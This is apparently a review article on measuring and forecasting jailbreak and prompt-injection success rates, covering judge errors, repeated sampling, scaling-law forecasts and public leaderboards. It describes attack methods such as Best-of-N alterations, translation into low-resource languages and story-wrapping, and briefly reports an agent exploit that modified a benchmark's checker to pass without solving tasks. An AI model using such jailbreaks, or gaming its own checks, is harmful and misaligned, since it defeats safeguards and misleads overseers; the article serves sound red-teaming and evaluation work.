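The last column is probably too high, because the errors cluster. Of the 34 false alarms that OpenAI Moderation raised on Llama 3, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successes on the same model, 14 of them answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. The person who labelled the answers required fake news to be plausible enough to do damage, and another person might have used a different standard.

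### One benchmark under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), with the same 50 requests for each. They judged the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, is instructed to check whether each answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is.

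One of the jailbreaks translates each request into low-resource languages (those with little training text), such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 combinations of request and model according to keyword matching, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the model judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 answers that went to the classifier only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

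The classifier was not more lenient than the model judge on every attack. DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in a layered science-fiction story, scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the model judge.

Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three procedures gave a success rate of 0%. With 100 answers per request, keyword matching gave 100%, the classifier 80% and the model judge 50%. Keyword matching reached 100% because every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, but some of those answers were incoherent. A manual check gave roughly 42%, but it was informal and relied on one person's judgement.

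If the true success rate within 100 attempts is 42% and the model judge's extra eight percentage points are all false alarms, the judge wrongly marked four of the 29 unbroken requests as broken. Independent errors on about 0.15% of answers would produce that many false alarms. A judge can therefore be very accurate on single answers and still overstate the success rate by about a fifth.

The number and arrangement of attempts also changed which attack looked better. On Vicuna, according to the model judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests with five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with a single answer. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five answers and cut the rewriting attack to one such search, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Cutting the searches reduced both the number of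 answers and the number of starting points for rewriting, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The full experiment was run only once, with no significance tests. If the two attacks succeed or fail independently on each request, the original 32-point gap is about 3.4 standard errors and the reversed gap is larger still, so the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. The model judge is a bigger weakness, because nobody checked it against independent labels in this setting. All three targets are small, and two date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models.

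### Judges that change their verdicts

A language model acting as judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. This explains why attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. They tested four jailbreaks on five open-weight models, with two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. The success rate of PAIR, one of the jailbreaks, fell from 96% to 80%.

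With the judge's temperature at zero, success rates stayed the same in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. They would have fallen there too if the experiment had captured jailbreaks that work only some of the time. The drop at nonzero temperatures therefore doesn't show that the jailbreaks themselves are unreliable, although Monteuuis and colleagues introduce the work by complaining that jailbreaks fail when people reuse them.

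The drop also doesn't prove that a single verdict overstates success by 12 to 24 points. Random errors in a single verdict can go in either direction, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can only remove successes. A judge that recognises a particular harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. Without human labels, a reader can't tell how many of the lost successes were real. A majority vote over several verdicts would reduce random noise with less of this bias. Neither method helps when the judge consistently gets an answer wrong, and setting the temperature to zero only makes such errors repeatable.

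The paper contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. According to its results section, the same change lowers success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for the jailbreak Crescendo when an attack counted as a success only if all ten verdicts were harmful. The second account comes with specific figures and makes more sense, because a noisier judge is less likely to return the same verdict ten times.

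The sample size is also unclear. The main text mentions an evaluation set of ten prompts, while an appendix gives confidence intervals calculated for 1,000 prompts with five runs each. With 5,000 independent runs, the 95% interval around a success rate of 80% would be about one percentage point either way. With 50 runs, it would extend from 67% to 89%, and it should be even wider because runs on the same prompt are not independent.

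Randomness in verdicts matters most when an attack keeps trying until it gets a harmful verdict. Best-of-N, one of the four jailbreaks, tries up to 10,000 random alterations of a request and normally stops at the first harmful verdict, even if that verdict occurred by chance. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row before an attack could stop, the success rate under the ten-verdict rule rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

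### Reviewing the answers that decide the result

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the answers that repeated sampling selects. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from five attacks on four open-weight models. The labellers confirmed only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of the same answers. The sample leaves out everything the first judge called harmless, so these results don't show that judges are guessing in general, but the flagged answers determine whether a goal counts as broken.

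Voting among different judges helps little if they are wrong about the same cases. One of the four judges was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong.

The problem is worse for robust models because attacks rarely succeed against them. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are real successes, as πs / (πs + (1 − π)f), where π is the true success rate, s is the judge's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. If attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of only 8%. The paper describes a tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

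Schwinn and colleagues correct success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), two people labelled 400 flagged answers. Precision was 59% when the model gave a single answer and 54% when it gave many but the judge flagged only one. Even so, correction lowered success within 50 attempts only slightly, for example from 73% to 70% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on Gemma 3 1B, because most broken goals had several flagged answers.

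If each flagged answer has an independent 54% chance of being real, at least one of five is real 98% of the time. Independence is doubtful, however, because Schwinn and colleagues found goals on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Five flagged answers to such a goal are hardly better evidence than one. The corrected single-answer figures also need checking, because they are only about a fifth lower than the originals, while a precision of 59% implies they should be two fifths lower.

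Another correction comes from medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate s and f from answers that people have labelled, and calculate

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

The formula assumes that the judge errs as often on the labelled answers as on those in the test. It works well when success rates are in the middle of the range, but poorly when successes are rare. Suppose a test makes 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, and attacks succeed 20% of the time on five goals and never on the others. A judge with s = 90% and f = 1% flags about 189 of the 10,000 answers. The measured attempt-level rate is 1.9%, which the formula corrects to 1.0%, the true rate. But if the tester estimated f from 200 labelled failures, of which the judge flagged two, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the corrected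 rate could be anywhere from below zero to 2.0%.

Reading the 189 flagged answers works much better. If the judge's errors are independent, it marks about 65% of the goals as broken, and human review cuts this to the true 5%. The attempt-level rate falls to 0.9%, slightly too low because of the judge's misses. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Before the test, define success and fix the judge's model version, instructions, cutoff and temperature. Wan and colleagues found that moving the cutoff on a five-point scale from 3 to 5 changed the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3% on the same answers. A temperature of zero is a sensible default, though commercial services may still vary.
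2. Use a different judge for the final count from the one that guided the attack, because the search may have learned to exploit the first judge's errors.
3. Have people review every flagged answer. If there are too many, they can read each goal's flagged answers in random order until they confirm one. This establishes which goals are broken, but estimating how often attacks succeed on each goal requires a random sample of its flagged answers.
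4. Have people review some unflagged answers too, to estimate misses. In the example, a random sample of 300 with no misses would still allow for about 98 missed successes among the 9,811 unflagged answers. It is more efficient to sample heavily from answers that scored just below the cutoff and from goals with no confirmed success, then weight the results by the chance of selection.
5. Report the results before and after correction, with the number of answers reviewed and the error rates for each model and attack.

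The last step needs separate labels for each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a single labelled set can bias comparisons if the judge's accuracy differs between models.

### Programmatic checks in agent tests

A hijacked agent often leaves traces that a program can check. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo inspects the simulated environment after each run to see, for instance, whether the agent sent an email or transferred money. Such a program always gives the same verdict on the same final state, so random errors can't accumulate over many attempts, though the program can still apply a bad rule.

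Some rules for counting an attack as successful are too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants all of the user's unread emails. AgentDojo counts the attack as successful only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one, so an agent that leaks nine out of ten passes the test. *Render Before Reading* (2026) deals with this by also reporting a relaxed success rate, which counts attempts at the harmful action even when the details are wrong or incomplete.

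Other rules are too lenient. Agent Security Bench, another test of prompt injection, counts any use of the attacker's tool as a success. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that filtering tool outputs cut the success rate on this benchmark from 69% to 16%. They attribute the remaining 16% to attack tools that do nothing harmful or return harmless-looking text. These false alarms accumulate over attempts even though the check is not random, because an agent that uses a harmless tool in 1% of runs will probably use it at least once in 100 runs.

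The agent must not be able to change the check or the evidence. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three coding benchmarks without solving any task. It worked because the official checker ran its tests in a container that the agent could modify. *Veritas* also gives the final state priority over the agent's own account, since an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so. A tester can test the check by running it on one case where the attacker's goal is fully achieved, one where nothing happened and several where the agent completed only part of the goal.

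Some goals, such as producing a misleading summary, leave no change of state to check, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the attack succeeded. The direction of the judging errors varies. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked equal numbers of successes and failures from two judges, and every error they found was a false alarm. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a second model re-scored 178 attempts and disagreed with the first about harm on 14. In 11 of these, the second model recorded harm where the first had recorded a failure. A person would have to read the records of those 14 attempts to establish which model was right.

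## Predicting success rates beyond the attempts that were run

A tester who makes 100 attempts per goal can calculate the success rate within any number of attempts up to 100. Going further requires an assumption about the goals that haven't been achieved. One might be achieved on the next attempt, another after a million and a third never, but so far all three have the same record of 100 failures. Forecasting methods use the pattern of successes on the other goals to estimate how many goals of each kind remain.

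### A power law for random alterations

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The Best-of-N attack, mentioned earlier, repeatedly sends a harmful request with letters scrambled, capitalised and replaced at random, and stops at the first answer that a judge flags. The experiment made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and people reviewed every flagged answer. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Sending Claude each request once, unaltered, had worked 0.6% of the time. Developers have since replaced all these models, but most forecasts still start from the pattern in these results.

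For most models, the success rate approximately followed

−log(ASR@k) = a × k^(−b),

with different constants a and b for each model. This is a power law, which looks like a straight line on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR@k) nearly equals the share of goals still unbroken. Success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, which implies a b of about 0.28. Extending the line to 100,000 attempts would give 88%.

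Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate within 10,000 attempts for text, or 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech. Forecasts were consistently too low for the models that attackers broke most often.

On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the curves flattened after many attempts because of the judge, not because the attack had reached its limit. The attack stopped on a request once the judge flagged a response. If a reviewer then rejected the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had attempts left.

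### How exponential decay turns into a power law

A power law is surprising because, on any single goal, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. If p is 1%, the chance that all attempts fail is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, the same tenfold increase in attempts only halves the share of goals on which every attempt has failed.

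Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by differences in difficulty between goals. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10% for half of the goals, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth and 0.01% for the remaining eighth. The share of goals still unbroken is 65% after 10 attempts per goal, 33% after 100 and 16% after 1,000. Each group shrinks exponentially, but the next is only beginning to shrink by the time one has gone, so every tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the total. The pattern ends when no harder group is left, with 4.6% of the goals unbroken after 10,000 attempts and practically none after 100,000.

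Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of goals with success probability p is close to C × p^(b−1) when p is near zero, the share still unbroken after many attempts is approximately

C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Roughly speaking, the goals that survive k attempts are those with p below 1/k, and their share of all goals is proportional to k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies a density of this form near zero.

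*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports one exception, Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the attempts allowed, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

A new list of goals may not have the required density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a wide range of difficulty and because researchers prefer to write about striking patterns. Someone who builds a test from 20 goals of similar difficulty should not expect a power law.

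### The beta-binomial forecast

Fitting a straight line to the success curve is also statistically weak. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the values of ASR@k for different k come from the same attempts and have different variances, whereas ordinary regression assumes independent errors with equal variance. The slope early in the curve can also differ from the slope later on. Suppose the unbroken share is 0.9 × k^(−0.5) + 0.1 × k^(−0.1). The first term is larger at the start, and the second is larger later. A line through the results for 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 2.7% of goals will be unbroken after 10,000, but the true figure is 4.9%.

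A better approach is to model the success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed success rates into bins and fitted a distribution to the bins. Kazdan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, showed that this method can overestimate how many goals have success rates near zero. They fitted the distribution to the raw counts of successes instead. Their forecasts were at least as good as the older ones in every comparison with 10,000 real attempts per problem. Feng and colleagues developed the same idea for jailbreaks and called it SABER.

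SABER assumes that the goals' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α controls how many goals have p near zero, and a smaller α means more of them. For a goal with a known p, the chance of c successes in n attempts is the ordinary binomial probability. Averaging it over the beta distribution gives

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

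where B(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x−1) × (1 − p)^(y−1) from 0 to 1. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all goals and has a computer find the α and β that make the product as large as possible. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence that its p is low, but not as proof that it is zero.

The forecast follows from what each failure reveals. After i failures in a row on a goal, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + i), because every failure makes it more likely that the goal is a hard one. The share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is the product of the chances of failure at every step:

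(β / (α + β)) × ((β + 1) / (α + β + 1)) × … × ((β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)).

Late in the sequence, the chance of success on the next attempt is close to α/i, where i is the attempt number. These small chances add up to roughly α × log k over k attempts, so the product of the chances of failure shrinks in proportion to k^(−α).

The constant in front of k^(−α) depends on both parameters, but the tester can avoid calculating it by starting from the measured success rate at n attempts. This is the anchored estimator:

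predicted ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

If attacks have broken 40% of the goals after 100 attempts each and α is 0.3, each further tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken 60% by 10^0.3, or about two. The forecast success rate is therefore about 70% at 1,000 attempts and 85% at 10,000.

The forecast is sensitive to small errors in α. For 1,000 attempts, an α of 0.2 gives 62% and an α of 0.4 gives 76%. Feng and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the forecast from the upper and lower limits for α, but they treat the starting rate as exact. With 100 goals, a measured 40% has a standard error of about five points if the tester wants to generalise to other goals, so the interval should be wider.

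### How well it worked on 159 requests

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts per request and used a random 100 of them to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a naive method that puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, where k is the number of attempts.

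The naive estimate stays at zero for any request with no successes in 100 attempts, so its forecast for 1,000 attempts is hardly higher than the share of requests already broken.

SABER's average error might have been larger on a harder test, because the true success rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, which left little room for large errors. The largest error was for random alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted a success rate of 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. It therefore predicted that 17.5% of requests would remain unbroken, when the true share was 11.4%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. With 40 requests instead of 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

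The fitted values of α explain the reversal described in the first part, where random alterations overtook ADV-LLM within 15 attempts. ADV-LLM uses a trained model to write text that it appends to each request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted distributions imply that a single attempt succeeds 27% of the time for ADV-LLM and 15% for random alterations. But α is 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random alterations, so the success rate of random alterations rises faster with more attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for random alterations.

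According to the formula in the SABER paper, risk grows slowly with more attempts when α is small. A tenfold increase in attempts breaks only 21% of the remaining unbroken goals if α is 0.1, but 90% if α is 1. One remark in the paper gets this backwards, saying that risk grows rapidly when α is small and that a high success rate may then need surprisingly few attempts.

The remark accompanies a formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate τ:

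n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ))^(1/α).

When the success rate is 40% after 100 attempts, reaching 90% takes about 8,800 attempts with α at 0.4, 39,000 with α at 0.3 and 780,000 with α at 0.2. The same uncertainty in α that shifts a forecast for 1,000 attempts by a few percentage points can thus change the required number of attempts by a factor of almost 90. The paper's three tests of this formula all started from 200 attempts, and the actual numbers needed were 223, 320 and 484, so they hardly tested forecasts far beyond the starting point.

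### Slopes that change along the way

SABER and the straight-line method both assume a fixed exponent at large k. *Escaping Alignment* questions that assumption. It ran 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models and measured the exponent over successive ranges of k. On the 7-billion-parameter model, with the stricter of two judges, the exponent rose from 0.13 at about 30 attempts to 0.65 at about 3,000. A straight line fitted to the first 100 attempts implied an exponent between 0.13 and 0.28 throughout.

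The paper proposes that the logarithm of p approximately follows a bell curve across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster on a logarithmic graph. The paper fitted each method to results from at most 100 alterations per request and compared the forecasts with the results up to 10,000. The bell curve's forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.05 to 1.23, depending on the model and judge, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 for the beta distribution and 1.4 to 20 for the straight line.

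A rising exponent may also explain why the straight-line and beta forecasts in the other two papers were usually too low. In the example that starts from 40% after 100 attempts, raising the average exponent over the next tenfold increase from 0.3 to 0.45 would raise the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 70% to 79%. But *Escaping Alignment* tested small open-weight models, and most of its experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which an attacker using a commercial service cannot do. The bell curve also fitted one set of letter-scrambling attacks, but the paper did not test rewording or any attack that learns.

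Success can also accelerate more abruptly. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, compared plain requests with requests that carried an attack string, and then sampled many answers to each. Without the string, or when the string was weak relative to the model's safety training, the unbroken share fell as a power of k. A strong attack string added an exponential factor:

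unbroken share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

Whether the power law continues depends on the hardest goals. If some goals have p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the hardest goal has some minimum success probability, μ is approximately that minimum, and attacks soon succeed on every goal. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent as it would when μ is above zero, while the curve for a stronger model, which the paper calls GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a straight line.

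The exponential factor has no visible effect until k approaches 1/μ, so it is easy to miss in a small test. Suppose again that 40% of goals are broken after 100 attempts and the exponent is 0.3, but that μ is 0.1%. Between 100 and 1,000 attempts, the exponential factor is e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and the success rate reaches 88%, compared with 70% without it. By 10,000 attempts, the success rate is almost 100%.

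*Escaping Alignment* attributes such bends to the limited number of requests. The hardest request on any finite list eventually determines the shape of the curve, and a longer list only delays this. If there were a true minimum success probability, the curve would instead bend at about the same place for any large list.

Both explanations predict the same results for the goals on the list, but they differ on other goals. If there is a true minimum, a persistent attacker would soon achieve all of those too, but if the bend comes from a short list, harder goals may exist outside it. *Escaping Alignment* establishes its explanation only for its own data, which do not include the attack strings that Halder and colleagues used, so the question remains open for those attacks.

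### Forecasting the worst prompt at deployment

The methods so far predict what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same goals. A developer may also want to know what happens when people send many different prompts. For example, if the most dangerous of 1,000 test prompts works one time in 1,000, how often will the most dangerous of a million work?

Jones and colleagues define a prompt's "elicitation probability", p, as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and look only at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score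 rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by a constant factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a success probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −4 and −3, so the factor is 3/4. The exponent for the worst of 10,000 prompts should then be about −2.25, which gives a success probability of about 0.6%. For a million prompts, the forecast is about 5%.

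The main test used the model-written prompts about 19 dangerous substances mentioned earlier, with two Claude models and their versions before safety training. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest success probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. They compared this method with fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the test prompts. That fit had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250, because it depends mostly on typical prompts, which are little help in predicting the extremes.

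The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to conclude wrongly that a release is safe.

An error by a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds because most of the probabilities were tiny. They were tiny because the test measured the chance of one exact sentence, so a model could give the same information in other words without counting as a success. Measuring one exact sentence let the experimenters calculate each probability directly, without sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. The forecasts were also right 75% of the time about whether the best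 prompt would work more than half the time.

SABER's long-range forecast depends on the goals with the lowest success probabilities, because those take the most attempts to achieve. The extreme-value forecast for the worst prompt depends instead on the prompts with the highest success probabilities. A tester therefore can't take an α from one and use it in the other. SABER is the right method when an attacker gets 1,000 tries at stealing a particular file, and the extreme-value method is right when a million users each send a different prompt.

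### Where forecasts fail

Some goals may be impossible for a given attack, perhaps because a filter blocks every answer that contains a certain word. The success rate then has a ceiling below 100%, which a beta distribution cannot represent because it gives every goal some chance of success.

Suppose half of the goals are impossible and p is 10% for the other half. After 100 attempts per goal, practically all of the second half are broken, so success is 50% and will stay there. A beta distribution fitted to a large number of such goals has an α of about 0.29. The anchored estimator then predicts 74% after 1,000 attempts and 87% after 10,000:

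| Attempts per goal | True success rate | Anchored beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 50% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 87% |

Testing more goals of the same kind would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong forecast.

Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of the goals has p = 0 and the rest follow a beta distribution, so the success rate levels off at 1 − π as attempts increase. It is difficult to estimate π from a short test because very unlikely successes look like impossible ones. If a goal has p = 0.001%, there is a 99.9% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, but an attacker with a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. A ceiling in the data is therefore convincing only up to roughly the number of attempts tested.

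Dependent attempts cause a different error. As the 50-prompt example showed, an attacker who repeats one random prompt succeeds much less often than one who changes prompts. A forecast from a test that repeated prompts therefore applies to an attacker who repeats them in the same proportions. If the real attacker never repeats a prompt, the tester should fit the model to separate rewordings, counting each once.

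Attackers that learn violate the assumptions even more, because their success probability changes between attempts. If p is 0.1% for a goal, 300 independent attempts have a 26% chance of at least one success. If the attacker discovers a better technique after 100 attempts that raises p to 2%, the chance over the same 300 attempts is 98%, and the first 100 results would not have revealed the coming increase.

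For such attacks, the number of attempts may also be the wrong scale. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) instead measure progress against how much computation the attacker uses. They compare four kinds of attack, including ones that optimise a prompt or have a model revise it. A tester can fit a curve to several complete runs of an adaptive attack, but the curve would describe that attack's typical progress and could not predict a new technique.

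A forecast also applies only to one list of goals and one version of the attack. *Escaping Alignment* found that the typical success probability of a single attempt ranged from about 2% to 7% across HarmBench's six categories of request, as scored by the paper's main judge, so a list with a different mix of categories would have a different curve. Changing the attack's settings had a larger effect. Doubling the strength of the random noise raised the median success rate on one model from 0.1% to 4.5%. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, although real users and attackers change what they send.

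False alarms from the judge distort forecasts most on the hardest goals, where real successes are rarest. On the 20 hardest requests for one Qwen model, a person reviewed 97 answers that only the main judge in *Escaping Alignment* had flagged, and found two that were harmful. The judge flagged about 1.4% of all answers to these requests, so attacks on them seemed to succeed within a few hundred attempts. The exponential bend in that model's curve therefore came largely from the judge. With the stricter judge, no such bend was visible by 10,000 attempts.

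Missing data can instead make a forecast too high. Leaving out requests with too few successes to fit individually raised the typical success probability for Llama 3.1 8B from about 6% to 13%. The tester should keep these requests in the statistical model and treat their success probabilities as low but otherwise unknown.

### Checking a forecast on held-out attempts

The easiest check uses attempts the tester has already run. With 100 attempts per goal, the tester can fit a method to the first few and see whether it predicts the results of the rest. This is worth doing, but passing is weak evidence that the method will predict well beyond 100 attempts. In the example where half of the goals are impossible, success is 5% after one attempt and 33% after ten. A straight line through these results, with the unbroken share and the number of attempts both on logarithmic scales, predicts 52% after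 100 attempts, close to the true 50%. The same method applied to the results for 10 and 100 attempts predicts 63% after 1,000, which is 13 points too high.

A stronger check makes new attempts beyond the range of the fit. It only needs the goals that are still unbroken, since later attempts cannot change the status of the others:

1. Before the test, fix the goals, the attack, the model's settings, the judge and the largest k of interest. Make the same number of attempts on every goal, say 100, without stopping at a success.
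2. Compare the number of successes per goal with what the fitted distribution implies. In the example with impossible goals, the beta distribution implies that 24% of the goals should have between one and three successes. Fewer than 1% do, so the fit is clearly wrong.
3. Calculate the exponent over the last doubling, which is the base-2 logarithm of the unbroken share after 50 attempts divided by the unbroken share after 100. In the same example it is 0.007, far below the fitted 0.29, which suggests a ceiling. An exponent that is still rising suggests that the forecast will be too low.
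4. Write down the forecast, then continue on the unbroken goals until the first success or until 1,000 attempts in total. If 60 of 100 goals are unbroken and α is 0.3, about 30 of the 60 should fall. With independent outcomes, a result below 22 or above 38 would be hard to explain by luck. This takes at most 54,000 further attempts, against 90,000 for all the goals.
5. Have people review the flagged answers in this second batch, and resume the attempts on any goal where they reject the flag. Otherwise false alarms can make a bad forecast look accurate or produce a plateau like the one on Claude 3 Opus.
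6. Test the forecast on other goals as well, by fitting the model to a random half of the list and predicting the results for the other half. When *Escaping Alignment* did this with its stricter labels, its own model missed the unbroken share by a factor of 1.05 to 1.16, and the beta distribution by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6.
7. Compare the errors in the unbroken share as well as in the success rate. Predicting 98% when the true rate is 99% looks like an error of one point, but it doubles the number of goals that the attacker supposedly cannot achieve.

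If the forecast passes, the tester can refit the model to all the attempts and publish a prediction for 10,000 attempts, labeled as an extrapolation, with the results of the check. The prediction still assumes that the goals left after 1,000 attempts follow the same pattern as those achieved earlier. If 30 of 100 goals are left and the attacker has no chance on any of them, the true success rate at 10,000 attempts will be 70%, but a model with an α of 0.3 will predict 85%.

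## What public benchmarks and leaderboards report

Checking a forecast requires a record of every attempt, which outsiders rarely have. People who choose or regulate AI models mostly rely on public contests, benchmarks and leaderboards. Gray Swan pays the public to attack models and turns the successful attacks into benchmarks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* website lists the company's own test results for 78 model releases. FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks models by Timm and colleagues' estimates of the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. The newest measure is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

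| Source | What the headline figure counts | Attempts | Attacks | Error bars and breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest | Successes as a share of all attempts | As many as participants choose to make | Adaptive, written by people | 95% intervals by type of agent; share of goals broken on each model |
| Benchmark drawn from that contest | Share of 2,679 earlier successes that work again | One per attack | Static | Rates by model attacked and by the model each attack first broke |
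| Hazard Tracker, misuse tests | Chance of a break within one attempt | One | Jailbreaks of one or several turns | Scores by type of misuse; no intervals on the front page; private test items |
| FAR.AI leaderboard | Jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests, and the cost of finding one | 1,500 jailbreaks on 8 requests per domain, then up to 72 for the promising ones | Static | Wilson intervals for the number of jailbreaks; results by domain |
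| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Weighted mean of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered | Not part of the definition | Plain requests and common jailbreak techniques | Refusal rate also shown separately |

A model's score can vary widely from row to row. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time in the contest and 45% of the time on the benchmark drawn from it.

### From fixed lists to contests

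Early public benchmarks supplied a list of goals and left the attack to the researcher. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, have 510 and 100 harmful requests respectively. Each comes with a judge, so papers using the same benchmark can count successes the same way, but one attack may still use a single answer per request while another uses hundreds.

StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 requests, grades how specific and convincing each answer is, because many jailbreaks avoid a refusal but produce a useless answer. The average grade is also ambiguous, since 0.1 out of 1 could mean that one answer in ten was fully useful to the attacker or that every answer was slightly useful. AgentDojo tests agents rather than chat, but its ready-made attacks are fixed, and new attacks from CAISI raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

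Developers also chose which tests to report. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks, including HarmBench, on 24 models.

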